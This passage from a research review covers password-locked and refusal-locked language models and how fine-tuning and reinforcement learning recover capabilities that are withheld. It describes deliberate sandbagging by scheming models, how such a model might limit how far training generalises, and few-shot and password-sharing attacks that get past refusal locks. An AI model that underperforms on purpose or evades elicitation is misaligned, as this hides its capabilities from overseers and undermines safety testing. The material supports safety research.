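Even a lock that resisted every attempt to bypass it by prompting would open for anyone who had been told the password. The model receives only text, so it can't distinguish a subscriber from someone the subscriber gave the password to. One leak can therefore open the feature to everyone, and the provider can't cut off the person who leaked the password without changing it for every other subscriber.

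Changing the password is inconvenient because the model learned it in training. Liu et al. list SudoLM's single fixed key as a limitation and suggest several keys for different groups of users. He et al. object that the provider would have to repeat the fine-tuning for each new customer and feature. Greenblatt et al.'s locks also became less effective when each subject area had its own password.

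Su and colleagues argue that a wake word gives some protection even after it leaks, because a thief who resold access to the model would have to use a phrase containing the owner's brand name. This would probably deter very few people, since the reseller's software could add the phrase to each request without customers seeing it.

A random password prevents guessing, but users can still share it. He and his colleagues also consider extraction, in which an attacker gets the password out of the model. They therefore decided that a lock for paying customers should not use a password.

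### Moving the check out of the prompt

Locket relies on the customer accounts that providers already have. The provider's software records which features a customer has paid for and, when the customer logs in, attaches a refusal adapter for each feature they have not bought. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves without altering the original weights. A customer who has bought only mathematics gets a model that refuses coding, summarisation and so on. The prompt contains no credential to guess or forge, so an attacker has to overcome the refusal itself.

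To make the refusal hard to overcome, the researchers train each adapter against a simulated attack on the model's internal activity. The training data pairs each question about the feature with a fixed refusal and a useful answer. At each step, the training procedure first looks for the small disturbance to the internal activity that would do most to make the model answer. It then adjusts the adapter so that the model refuses despite the disturbance. For one question, the loss to reduce is:

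$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = -\log \pi(c \mid x, \delta)\ -\ \log\bigl(1 - \pi(r \mid x, \delta)\bigr)$$

Here *x* is the question, *c* the refusal, *r* the useful answer and δ the disturbance, which has a fixed maximum size. π is the probability the model gives to a response. The first term rewards the refusal and the second penalises the useful answer. A separate term keeps the model's behaviour in general conversation close to the original. Researchers using this method, called latent adversarial training, don't need to predict the wording of future attacks, because the disturbance stands in for whatever effect a hostile prompt might have inside the model.

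A customer with several locked features needs several adapters at once, and simply adding them together made the model refuse everything. Some versions answered every prompt with a string of apologies. He and colleagues dealt with this by limiting the strength of the combined adapter in each layer of the model:

$$\Delta W \leftarrow \Delta W \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau \, \max_i \lVert \Delta W^i \rVert}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert}\right)$$

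Each Δ*W<sup>i</sup>* is the change that one adapter makes to the layer's weights, and Δ*W* is their sum. The double bars denote a change's norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch any input to the layer. If the norm of the sum is more than τ times the largest norm of any single adapter, the software scales the sum down to that limit. The best value of τ ranged from 0.45 to 0.9, depending on the model and the features.

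With up to four features locked, every locked feature scored zero and the others scored within about seven percentage points of the original model. The researchers chose τ partly on samples from the test sets, so these results may slightly overstate how well the locks work. With six or seven features locked, some locked subjects scored as high as 0.12, and scores on unlocked subjects fell further. Locking one feature can also lower scores on features that overlap with it. Locking general knowledge in the Llama model reduced its mathematics score from 0.28 to 0.22, because the general knowledge questions include some mathematics.

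Each Locket adapter adds less than 2% to the number of weights and takes about a second to attach at login. Locket needs only four adapters to lock any combination of four features, whereas training a separate model for each combination would require 15 models, or 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 for N features.

He and colleagues count Locket as immune to credential sharing. That is true of passwords in the prompt, but people can still share an account. Shared accounts are easier for the provider to deal with than shared passwords, since it can limit or close one account without retraining the model. The researchers also expect that stronger attacks may get past Locket's refusals. They ran the attacks on their own defence, and an outside team with more time might well do better than 5%.

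### Examples in the prompt

Greenblatt and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations is often enough to open a password lock. They did not compare this with few-shot prompting, so the result does not show whether putting the same demonstrations in the prompt would also have opened the lock. Later papers sometimes cite the result as if it applied to demonstrations of any kind.

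The researchers left out the comparison with few-shot prompting because they think it shares the weaknesses of all prompting. A model that is deliberately underperforming need not follow the pattern in the examples. Few-shot prompting can be unreliable on ordinary models too. It sometimes works even when the answers are shuffled among the examples, which suggests that the examples often help more by showing what kind of response to give than by showing how to solve the problem. A password-locked model has also learned to ignore any prompt without the password, so the researchers wanted to know what fine-tuning could do once prompting had failed.

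The team also argues that it is easy to train a model to ignore examples, citing the MMLU lock, which held even though every prompt included a correct example. But each prompt had only one example, and the model had seen the same arrangement throughout its training. The researchers did not train the other locks this way and expected them to be weak against few-shot prompts.

Direct tests on locked models are scarce. The clearest is the many-shot attack by He and colleagues, which, despite its name, used only two, four or eight examples. They reported the best result for each lock. On DeepSeek's mathematics model, the examples got past the refusal 92% of the time for database queries, 64% for summarisation, 57% for mathematics and 12% for general knowledge. On the Llama model, the figures were 26% for database queries, 72% for summarisation, 90% for mathematics and 12% for general knowledge.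 The mathematics examples were easy problems, so an attacker could have written them without solving anything difficult.

A handful of examples can defeat some refusal locks, but how well this works varies a great deal with the model and the subject. Examples probably help against a refusal because they show a series of questions that were all answered, and a model that continues the pattern will answer the next one too. A model under an imitation lock already answers in the right form, but badly, so the examples would have to improve the quality of its answers. Researchers could test whether they do by giving one locked model the same set of worked answers, first in the prompt and then as training data, and comparing the share of the performance gap that each method recovers.

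## How many training examples open a lock?

Training on one demonstration often recovers most of a locked skill when the answers are long, as in programming or competition mathematics. Multiple-choice questions take a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues found this using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on locked models with about seven billion weights. In later studies, SFT also unlocked models with up to 70 billion weights. It is less clear how many demonstrations a tester would need if a model withheld a skill for some reason other than a trained password.

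### Worked answers in the prompt and in training

The conference version of the 2024 paper adds a small test of few-shot prompting on the mathematics lock. With one to ten worked examples in the prompt, the model still did badly unless the prompt also contained the password. Training a locked model on very few examples was enough, and Krasheninnikov says that eight recover most of the performance in mathematics.

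Prompting works better against some other locks. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) tested several elicitation methods on models locked for the study. The paper's summary describes few-shot prompting as fairly effective and fine-tuning as the most effective method. In both studies, training on examples worked better than showing them in a prompt, but the studies differ on how much prompting helped.

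### One demonstration, repeated hundreds of times

For each task, Greenblatt and colleagues took some demonstrations from the elicitation problems, trained the locked model on them and tested it without the password. They used between one and 512 demonstrations, and up to about 4,000 for MMLU. When they had only a few, they repeated them many times. For *k* demonstrations, where *k* is below 256, they tried three numbers of passes:

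$$\text{passes} \in \left\{\frac{256}{k},\ \frac{512}{k},\ \frac{1024}{k}\right\}$$

The researchers made 256, 512 or 1,024 training passes over a single demonstration, 32, 64 or 128 passes over a set of eight, and one, two or four passes over sets of 256 or more.

On programming, mathematics and code critiques, training on 512 demonstrations was not much better than training on four. In mathematics, the locked model solved about 3% of the problems without the password and about 45% after training on 512 demonstrations, which is close to its score with the password. On tasks that need a long answer, one demonstration was often enough to close most of the gap between the model's scores with and without the password.

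This matches Roger's prediction in *Password-locked models*. A likely reason is that the locked model has already learned both ways of answering, so the demonstration only has to make the good one more likely when there is no password, without teaching the model mathematics.

Besides the one demonstration, a real tester would need some other problems to decide when to stop training. Those problems don't need worked solutions, but the tester has to be able to mark the model's answers. The researchers used the test scores instead. For each number of demonstrations, they reported the result from whichever number of passes gave the best average test score. Choosing the best of three results also makes the scores a little optimistic.

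Each SFT run on the three tasks with long answers took only about an hour on one GPU, so someone with access to the weights could try many sets of demonstrations. Much of the computing in these experiments went into testing the models after training.

The choice of weak policy made little difference to how many demonstrations SFT needed. The researchers built locks that imitated six different weak models, with between 400 million and seven billion weights, and SFT opened them with similar numbers of demonstrations. A lock that produced random text needed slightly more. This helps testers, who usually won't know what the model has learned to imitate.

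### Why a one-letter answer teaches less

An MMLU demonstration consists of a question and a single letter. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that such an example is less informative than a complete program or solution, and easier to memorise. Roger and Greenblatt make the same point in terms of bits, the standard unit of information. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. The information that an answer adds depends on how unlikely the model thought each part of it was:

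$$\text{information in bits} = -\sum_{t} \log_2 p(y_t \mid x,\ y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the problem, *y<sub>t</sub>* is the answer's *t*-th word fragment, and *p* is the probability the model assigned to that fragment given the problem and the earlier fragments. If a model assigns equal probability to the four letters in a multiple-choice question, the correct letter carries two bits. A written solution with 200 fragments averaging half a bit each would carry 100 bits, as much as 50 such multiple-choice answers.

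A correct letter is also weak evidence about which of the two behaviours the tester wants. The MMLU model was right about 60% of the time with the password and about 35% without it, so a correct letter is only about 1.7 times as likely under the strong behaviour as under the weak one. In mathematics, the scores were about 45% and 3%, so a correct solution is about 15 times as likely. By this measure, around five correct letters provide as much evidence as one correct solution.

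Training does not use evidence this efficiently, and five is still far fewer than a few hundred. Memorisation probably explains some of the difference. A model can memorise the demonstrated letter for each training question without changing how it answers other questions, which is harder when the demonstration is a page of reasoning. The researchers also set the learning rate for MMLU to a tenth of the rate for the other tasks, so each training step changed the weights less. That may have raised the number of examples needed.

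More recent work suggests that the number of bits in an example matters less than how many of them apply to other examples. *Bits That Count* (2026) measures how much information a model absorbs during fine-tuning that helps it predict new examples, using a metric from *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. In many cases, a few bits from one example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. A short answer can be enough if what the model learns from it carries over to the rest of the task.

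### Demonstrations that are wrong or hard to imitate

A tester who can't solve the problems may have to train the locked model on answers from a weaker model. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on their locked models, using answers from Llama-7B, an older general-purpose model. After training, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but worse than they did with the password, often by a wide margin.

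The researchers think it may be too hard for a locked model to copy all of Llama-7B's mistakes. A mistake in a long calculation can be close to arbitrary, while the correct steps around it follow a pattern that the stronger model has already learned. Training on a mixture of the two would favour the correct steps. This is called weak-to-strong generalisation, and here it closed only part of the gap. Adding more demonstrations did not make up for their poor quality.

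This matters for safety testing. Greenblatt and colleagues point to Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which tested for dangerous weapons-related and hacking skills by fine-tuning the model on answers from an earlier version of Claude. If Claude 3 had been withholding a skill, its score after this training might have been well below what it could do, so a low score would be reassuring only if the earlier model's answers were good.

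The researchers also asked whether training a locked model on mediocre answers temporarily improves its performance before it learns to imitate them. If so, a tester could benefit by stopping the training early. They saw this only in mathematics with Llama-7B's answers, and the effect was small.

Some locks had a second password, which made the model imitate middling answers. After training on middling demonstrations, these models reached that level faster and matched it more closely. The small early improvement also shrank a little. A lock's builder could therefore make it somewhat more resistant by building in a plausible level of performance that matches the demonstrations a tester is likely to have.

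Correct answers can also be hard to imitate. On the critique task, SFT on GPT-4's critiques left a large gap, and adding more critiques never closed it. The critiques were good, but the locked model could not fit them well. The strong policy had gone through a form of reinforcement learning, which made it better than a model that had only learned to copy GPT-4's critiques.

For mathematics and programming, however, GPT-4's solutions worked about as well as the strong policy's own. Testers therefore don't always need answers in the model's natural style, but they may find it hard to predict which tasks will be like mathematics and which like critiques.

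### Training on the weak answers

Fine-tuning might open a lock by damaging the part of the model that checks for the password. If so, any intensive training could open it, and the content of the demonstrations would hardly matter. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by training the locked models on more answers from the weak policy, which the models were already imitating.

This slightly raised the score on two of the four tasks, probably mathematics and critiques, judging by the team's follow-up experiments. The gain was small compared with that from good demonstrations, and it was largest when training ran for four times as many passes as the researchers used for good demonstrations. They conclude that this effect explains only a small part of their main result.

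It is still strange that so few examples can unlock a model. In one follow-up experiment, researchers trained a locked mathematics model for 200 passes on two solutions from a weaker model, and its score on other problems rose substantially. Adding random noise to the weights did not produce this improvement, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. Training on 64 of the weaker model's solutions together had less effect than training on a few. But when the researchers made 16 separate runs on four solutions each and averaged the resulting weights, the improvement remained.

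The researchers can partly explain this. Even a poor solution contains fragments that a good solver would predict better than a bad solver would, perhaps because the weak model got lucky. Memorising those fragments could strengthen the good behaviour. When the researchers trained only on fragments that the weak behaviour predicted better, the effect fell by about half, and they have no good explanation for what remained.

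It is also hard to build a lock that resists overfitting on a few weak answers. The team interrupted the locking process every 128 steps to overfit the model in this way, and continued until doing so no longer raised the score. Someone else could still undo this protection by training on about 2,000 weak answers for two passes and then overfitting on a few again. A small rise in score after fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the demonstrations, because it could come from memorising almost anything while the model's best performance remains hidden.

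### How unlocking spreads to other problems

A tester may have demonstrations for only some of the problems that a lock covers. Greenblatt and colleagues tried this by training on 512 demonstrations from one part of a task and testing the model on all of it. They divided the tasks in several ways:

- MATH by topic, into algebra, geometry and numbers
- MATH by difficulty, into four levels
- MMLU by subject, into science and technology, biology and medicine, law and business, and everything else
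- programming and mathematics, using one model with both skills locked

One set of experiments used a single password for every part. The other used a different password for each part, and the model learned to answer poorly if the prompt contained another part's password. The table gives approximate scores from the paper's charts, averaged over the parts.

| Division | Passwords | Score without the right password | Score with it |
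|---|---|---|---|
| MATH topics | One for all | 3% | 45% |
| MATH difficulty | One for all | 4% | 50% |
| MMLU subjects | One for all | 35% | 60% |
| Programming and MATH | One for all | 5% | 25% to 30% |
| MATH topics | One for each | 3% | 45% |
| MATH difficulty | One for each | 31% | 50% |
| MMLU subjects | One for each | 39% | 55% to 60% |
| Programming and MATH | One for each | 5% | 25% to 30% |

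Demonstrations from one part usually raised the average score as much as 512 demonstrations drawn from all the parts. In mathematics, the recovery spread to essentially every part. For example, a model trained only on algebra also recovered its ability in geometry. Training only on easier problems also unlocked the model's ability on harder ones. The researchers did not find this very surprising, because a few random problems were enough to unlock all of MATH.

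Results on MMLU depended more on which subject the demonstrations came from. Every MMLU prompt named its subject, which should have made it easy for the model to treat the subjects differently. Training on programming also unlocked mathematics, and vice versa. The researchers suggest that answering correctly in general may be a more prominent pattern inside the model than answering correctly in a single subject such as biology, and that training therefore tends to strengthen the general pattern.

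Separate passwords did little to stop unlocking from spreading from one lock to another. The most convincing evidence comes from the separate locks on topics, and on programming and mathematics. Before the training, these held much better than the locks on difficulty levels, where much of the skill was already visible.

Nor did the spread depend on having hundreds of examples. It was already strong with four demonstrations in mathematics and 16 in MMLU.

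This could help testers a lot, because they could train a model on problems they know how to solve and then measure it on problems they don't. If one lock covered both harmless and dangerous biology, training on demonstrations of harmless biology might reveal the dangerous skill, and nobody would have to write instructions for a weapon. Someone trying to misuse the model could do the same. Neither could rely on this method if the lock covered only one narrow task, because the model would already be performing at full ability on the other tasks they could train it on.

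When the researchers left one topic, such as algebra, out of the locking data, the lock spread to it anyway. They then trained the model on algebra demonstrations to see whether the lock was weaker there, but unlocking algebra took about as many demonstrations as usual. A tester therefore gains no obvious advantage from finding a topic that the lock's designer overlooked.

### Locks present from the start of training

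All of these locks were added to models that had finished pretraining. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning often makes only shallow changes, which further fine-tuning can easily undo. A natural objection is that a few demonstrations might remove a lock added after pretraining but fail against one that had developed along with the skill.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested this objection on a toy task because they could not afford to pretrain large models. The task has 32 simple functions, each of which turns four digits into four others. The prompt gives the starting digits and names the functions to apply, and the model writes the result of each step. In the paper's example, the first function turns 1 6 1 8 into 0 9 0 7, and the second turns that into 0 0 7 9. The model learned to apply all 32 functions correctly when given the password, but to leave the digits unchanged for 16 of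 them without it.

The researchers trained some models on this mixture from the beginning. Others first learned to apply all the functions correctly and were then locked through fine-tuning. The models locked from the beginning needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same score. All of them eventually unlocked, and the researchers consider the number of demonstrations small overall.

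This is a fair but partial reply to the objection. The toy models had 18 million weights, about 1/400 as many as the models in the main experiments, and their task was nothing like natural language. Needing four times as many demonstrations matters little when the original number is very small, but for a task like MMLU it could mean a thousand or more. Locks fine-tuned on more data were also harder to open, in experiments that went up to 200,000 examples. If that trend continued over the far larger amount of text used in pretraining, a lock formed there might be considerably harder to open than the toy result suggests.

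### Larger models and newer locks

SFT has continued to work as models have grown. Le and colleagues locked eleven models from three families, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, and compared SFT with their own method of editing a model's internal activity. On multiple-choice science questions, the two methods recovered similar shares of the gap for every model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, training on a single correct demonstration also worked on locked models with 70 billion weights.

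These studies are better evidence about the effect of model size than about the strength of the lock. Le and colleagues trained each lock on only 160 to 240 questions and trained only a small set of added weights. Greenblatt and colleagues used 5,000 problems for the mathematics lock and trained all of the model's weights. The toy models were easier to unlock when they had been locked with less data, so Le and colleagues' locks may have been relatively easy to open.

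Hofstätter and colleagues also tested a harder kind of lock, one with circuit breaking added. According to Le and colleagues, fine-tuning was the only method in that study that recovered a locked programming skill, while prompting and steering both failed.

Good demonstrations are harder to supply for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* warns that future models may use English in idiosyncratic ways when they reason, or may not reason in words at all. A tester could still write a correct final answer, but would have no correct chain of thought to go with it. Training on such demonstrations might help less, as in the critique task, where the model gained less from correct demonstrations because it could not fit them well.

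### Are locked skills unusually easy to recover?

Until the end of its training, a password-locked model practises performing at its best when the password is in the prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues worry that this makes the behaviour unusually *salient*, meaning that the model is relatively ready to produce it even without the password, so a few demonstrations might be enough to bring it out. An ordinary hidden skill, by contrast, could be one of thousands of half-developed abilities from pretraining, and no more salient than the rest. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* gives a similar warning about its own locked models.

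The worry applies most directly to programming and critiques, the two tasks for which the researchers had specially trained the strong policy. In mathematics, the strong policy was the original model without extra training. The mathematics lock also opened after a few demonstrations, so special training can't be the whole explanation. But the original model was already a mathematics model, and the locking process then trained it on its own solutions thousands of times.

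The model whose mathematics lock applied only to Spanish problems had never seen a good solution in the Spanish format, yet a few demonstrations were enough to make it solve other Spanish problems correctly. The reverse lock, with good solutions in Spanish and bad ones in English, was just as easy to remove. A model therefore doesn't need to have practised the exact kind of answer the tester wants. However, this test is only a little closer to unlocking an unpractised skill, because the model had recently practised good mathematics in the other format.

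Before locking the programming model, the researchers also trained it on various kinds of poor behaviour, so that weak answers would no longer be new to it. Roger and Greenblatt report that this had very little effect, though they describe it as a brief trial of a simple version.

Experiments on models that were never locked offer more support. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance that a pretrained model was missing. A new skill can hardly fit in so few weights, so the model must already have had most of it. In *Bits That Count*, bringing out an existing skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

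These results make it less likely that recovery from a few examples is specific to password locks. But the models in these experiments were not trained to withhold anything, and many of the skills were common ones that fine-tuning could be expected to bring out. The experiments don't show how many demonstrations it would take to bring out a skill that the model seldom uses.

Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that SFT may need many more demonstrations when good answers are less salient, which makes their results less informative about accidental failures of elicitation than about deliberate sandbagging. A model that deliberately gives a bad answer probably has a good one in mind, or at least knows how to look for one. Roger and Greenblatt add that accidental failures could also be easier to fix, because a model that isn't resisting might improve on many tasks after training on good answers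 to just a few.

### Models that withhold on purpose

These researchers worry most about a scheming model, one that pursues its own aims and underperforms to avoid attention. Its best work would probably come from reasoning rather than from good answers in its training data, and a few demonstrations may be less effective at bringing out that reasoning.

Roger and Greenblatt still expect SFT to put a lot of pressure on such a model. Each training step raises the probability of the demonstrated answer, whatever the model is trying to do. If the model predicts the demonstrations as well as it can, it performs well on that task and its aims may hardly change. If it keeps giving good answers a low probability, training will change something, possibly its aims or its beliefs about what its trainers know, until it no longer does so.

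Holding back only on problems missing from the training set wouldn't help the model either. Training that raises the probability of a good answer to one problem tends to raise the probability of good answers to similar problems, so the model would lose its ability to do badly on any part of the task. Roger and Greenblatt list some exceptions. The model might find a way to influence its own training. It might be able to tell whether it is writing an answer or processing someone else's. Or a future type of model might learn much less from each example.

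The effect on other tasks is harder to predict. A scheming model that goes along with training in algebra could still withhold its ability in biology. The locked models had no such plan, and nobody was trying to limit how far their training would spread, so Roger and Greenblatt think their results on spreading may be too optimistic. A scheming model could have some control over how it generalises, and might use it to keep the improvement as narrow as possible.

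To test for this, they propose *iterative malign initialisation*. One team tries to elicit a skill by training the model. Every so often, a second team retrains the model, choosing weights that will make the next round of training reveal as little as possible. The second team can't hand back a useless model, because its version must still fit the training data about as well as a real model would. If elicitation works despite this, the success can't be due to lucky generalisation. Roger and Greenblatt consider a precaution of this type necessary for strong safety guarantees when testers use reinforcement learning on a model that might be scheming, but the 2024 experiments did not include it.

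A reader similarly objected that sandbagging which arose in pretraining could be much more deeply ingrained than a fine-tuned lock. The researchers replied that this was a clear limitation of their experiments, but they still saw the experiments as a reason to be slightly less worried. They were most unsure whether training could change anything in a scheming model that would weaken the withholding, for example by making the model less inclined to scheme or giving it a stronger urge to answer well. They doubted that experiments on better locked models would settle the question.

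Some evidence suggests that locked models can't stand in for every kind of sandbagging model. Le and colleagues found that models' internal patterns differed depending on whether they had learned to sandbag from a prompt, SFT or reinforcement learning. SFT could still undo all three kinds of sandbagging, but success on one is weaker evidence about the others than it would be if they shared a mechanism.

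Roger and Greenblatt nevertheless expect that scheming models will need few demonstrations, partly because more capable models generally learn more from each example. For scheming models that work broadly like today's language models, they expect 100 optimal demonstrations to close 95% of the gap on any set of tasks as narrow as MATH. They give this a probability of "0.8%", but they also call the outcome likely, so they almost certainly meant 0.8, or 80%.

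An optimal demonstration is a very good answer that is close to how the model itself would do the task. People may be unable to write one if the model is better at the task than they are, or if they can't follow its form of reasoning. Roger and Greenblatt also point out that testers might not be able to get enough demonstrations to cover every dangerous skill. In those cases, testers would have to rely on judging the model's own attempts.

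## Can reinforcement learning open a lock without demonstrations?

Reinforcement learning (RL) can often open a lock when nobody can write a correct answer, if the locked model sometimes gets one right without the password. In the 2024 experiments, RL recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and code critiques. It did badly in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak solver, and it failed when the model had learned to produce random text.

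A tester who can't write a working program for a hard problem can still run the model's program and see whether it passes. OpenAI used reinforcement learning with this kind of feedback in 2025 to estimate the worst-case risk of its openly released gpt-oss models. In their main RL experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### Four ways to learn from scores

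The researchers compared four methods.

In each round of expert iteration, the model attempts each of 640 problems once. The trainer keeps the 64 best attempts, breaking ties at random, and fine-tunes the model on them as if they were demonstrations. The updated model then makes the next round's attempts. The researchers ran 50 rounds, or 32,000 attempts in all. They also tried keeping 16 or 256 attempts per round, but 64 worked best for the same amount of computing.

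Filtering followed by SFT uses the same numbers, but the weak policy writes every attempt, so the attempts don't improve with more rounds of training. This baseline shows how much a tester could gain just by picking out a weak model's best answers.

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the locked model makes two attempts at a problem, and if only one is right, training makes that one more likely relative to the other. DPO uses the loss given earlier for SudoLM and ignores pairs with equal scores. The researchers ran 12 rounds, with two attempts at each of 1,100 problems per round, or 26,400 attempts in all. In plain DPO, the original locked model writes the attempts for every round. In iterated DPO, the model as it stands at the start of each round writes that round's attempts and also serves as the frozen copy in the loss.

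Roger and Greenblatt count only expert iteration and iterated DPO as true RL, because these two explore again after each improvement. The team also tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard RL algorithm, but had trouble getting it to work. A typical RL run took about three hours on one GPU, compared with one hour for SFT.

### How a few lucky answers add up

Suppose 1% of a locked model's attempts are correct. A round of expert iteration with 640 attempts then produces about 6 correct ones. The trainer keeps 64 attempts, including all the correct ones, so about 10% of the training examples are correct. If the model's success rate rose to match, the next round would produce about 64 correct attempts, enough to fill the training set. A real model's success rate won't match its training examples so exactly, but this is how it can go from occasional lucky answers to a high score in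 a few rounds.

The climb can't start until the model gets something right. If each attempt has a probability *p* of being right, the chance of at least one right attempt among *n* is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The table applies this to expert iteration, assuming that *p* stays the same until a right attempt turns up.

| Right attempts | Expected number per round | Chance of any in one round | Chance of any in 50 rounds |
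|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.4 | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.64 | 47% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.064 | 6% | 96% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0064 | 0.6% | 27% |

If a round produces no correct attempts, the trainer keeps 64 incorrect ones at random, which trains the model further on its weak behaviour.

DPO has the same problem. A pair is useful only if exactly one of its two attempts is right, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. At a success rate of 1%, 1,100 problems yield about 22 useful pairs per round. At a success rate of one in 100,000, a round has about a 2% chance of yielding even one.

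A tester can compensate for a low success rate with more attempts. If a model succeeds at a rate of *p*, about 3/*p* attempts give a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. At a rate of one in 100,000, that means 300,000 attempts, which would take roughly 30 hours on one GPU at the speed of the 2024 runs. This is affordable for a small model writing short answers. It would be far more expensive if each attempt kept an AI agent busy for hours, and no realistic budget would be enough if the model succeeded once in a trillion attempts.

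The main difficulty may be finding the first good attempt. SFT on one demonstration often opens these locks, so a tester who found a correct attempt could train on it alone hundreds of times, instead of mixing it with 63 wrong ones. This probably wouldn't work if the attempt had reached the right answer by luck.

### What RL recovered from the locked models

In the main experiments, where the locked models imitated Pythia-1B, expert iteration and iterated DPO closed most of the performance gap on programming and critiques. On critiques, RL avoided the problem that had limited SFT, because the model learned from its own attempts instead of imitating GPT-4's. However, the researchers had also used iterated DPO to train the strong policy for critiques, so some of the gain may come from teaching the skill a second time. Programming is cleaner evidence because its strong policy was trained with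 SFT alone.

RL worked much less well on mathematics, where Pythia-1B is very poor. In his talk, Krasheninnikov compared mathematics locks that imitated Pythia models with seven billion, one billion and 400 million weights. RL opened the lock well when the imitated model was strong enough, but not when it produced too few good answers to reinforce. The choice of imitated model made almost no difference to SFT, which gets its good answers from outside the model.

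A low success rate doesn't fully explain the result in mathematics. The locked model still solved about 3% of the problems without the password, so a round of 640 attempts would include about 19 correct ones. Many of these may have been poor solutions that happened to end in the right number, and training on them would teach the model the faulty steps along with the answer. The correct attempts may also have been mostly on easy problems, but this seems less likely to matter, because SFT on easy problems also unlocked performance on harder ones.

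In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found something similar in models without locks. They used RL to train models from two open families, Qwen and Llama, on as few as eight problems. The Llama models reached high training scores sooner but improved less on new problems. In mathematics, their written reasoning often didn't support their correct answers, which suggests they were memorising. The Llama model with three billion weights gained 11 percentage points on a standard mathematics test, while a Qwen model half its size, pretrained on extra mathematics, gained 30.

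As Greenblatt and colleagues expected, RL failed on models that produced random text without the password. A random string of word fragments is almost never a working program, so there was nothing to reinforce. However, one of these models rose above chance after its first round of DPO. The researchers found this very surprising and suspect it is linked to the unexplained gains from training on a few weak answers. Whatever causes those gains is unlikely to explain their RL results in general, because RL also worked quickly in settings where the gains did not appear.

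RL, like SFT, worked about as well on the mathematics models that used a change of language and notation instead of a password, even though these models had never been trained on good answers in the locked format.

### When every attempt fails

A now common RL algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), shows clearly why training stalls without successes. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt receives an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

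$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for attempt *i*, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts at that problem. If one attempt in 16 is right, its advantage is about 3.9, and each wrong attempt's is about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO raises the probability of success above that of the reference model, a fixed model used for comparison during training. But the proof uses exact probabilities, while a real training run relies only on sampled attempts. In one run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the model.

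*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reports little or no improvement from GRPO on problems that a model had failed in all 64 attempts. Those failures don't prove that the model can't solve a problem, since a model that succeeds 2% of the time has about a 27% chance of failing 64 times in a row. The paper rewrites the problems in easier formats so that the model sometimes succeeds and can learn from those successes.

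More sophisticated RL algorithms may not help a model that never solves the task. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a model with 1.5 billion weights a puzzle about finding the right path out from the centre of a star-shaped network. The model never solved the hard version, which had ten branches of ten points each. They trained it with four RL methods, including some that reward useful intermediate steps or encourage varied attempts, and it still scored zero with each one. All four methods worked on a small version that the model could already solve about 20% of the time.

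Adding easier puzzles to the training set did work, without any change to the algorithm, but only when they required the same method as the hard ones. When half the puzzles had five branches of five points, the model learned to solve the hard ones too. Puzzles with only two branches didn't help, because the model learned to check two branches and then commit to an answer. Puzzles with very short branches didn't help either, because the model could solve them by lookup.

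This approach looks promising for locked models because unlocking spreads readily from easy problems to hard ones. A tester could begin RL on the problems the locked model sometimes solves. However, these puzzle results came from a model with no lock, and the training probably taught it a new method. If a tester got the same result from a suspect model, it would be hard to tell whether training had unlocked a hidden skill or taught a new one. The result would still show what someone could train the model to do.

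### Credit for partly right answers

Another way to get training started is to reward answers that are nearly right. Greenblatt and colleagues tried such continuous rewards on two tasks. For critiques, the reward was how similar in meaning the model's explanation was to GPT-4's. For programming, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated each program from 1 to 5, and the reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the grader gave each one. In DPO, each pair of answers was weighted according to the difference between their rewards.

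These rewards sped up training somewhat but changed the overall results very little. On programming, they eventually made the model worse, because the programs the grader rated highest weren't always correct.

Partial credit made a much bigger difference in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The paper used puzzles in an invented programming language, which no model could have seen in pretraining. A Qwen model with four billion weights solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. RL with a pass-or-fail reward produced no improvement. Rewarding the share of test cases that a program passed let the model improve, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of programs fully correct.

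The researchers then trained a model from this stage with the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs were fully correct. Then its success rate rose suddenly, and it eventually solved the whole family. Training with partial credit had already led the model to produce occasional complete solutions, which the pass-or-fail reward could then reinforce.

The results probably differ partly because the models started with different success rates. The locked programming models already got some answers right, so partial credit could only save time. Sun and colleagues started from a success rate of zero, where a pass-or-fail reward has no effect. Their grader also ran real test cases, while the 2024 programming experiment used another model's judgment. Partial credit might help more with a locked model that almost never succeeds, although a tester who stopped after the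 first few hundred steps could wrongly conclude that the method had failed.

### A few mediocre demonstrations first

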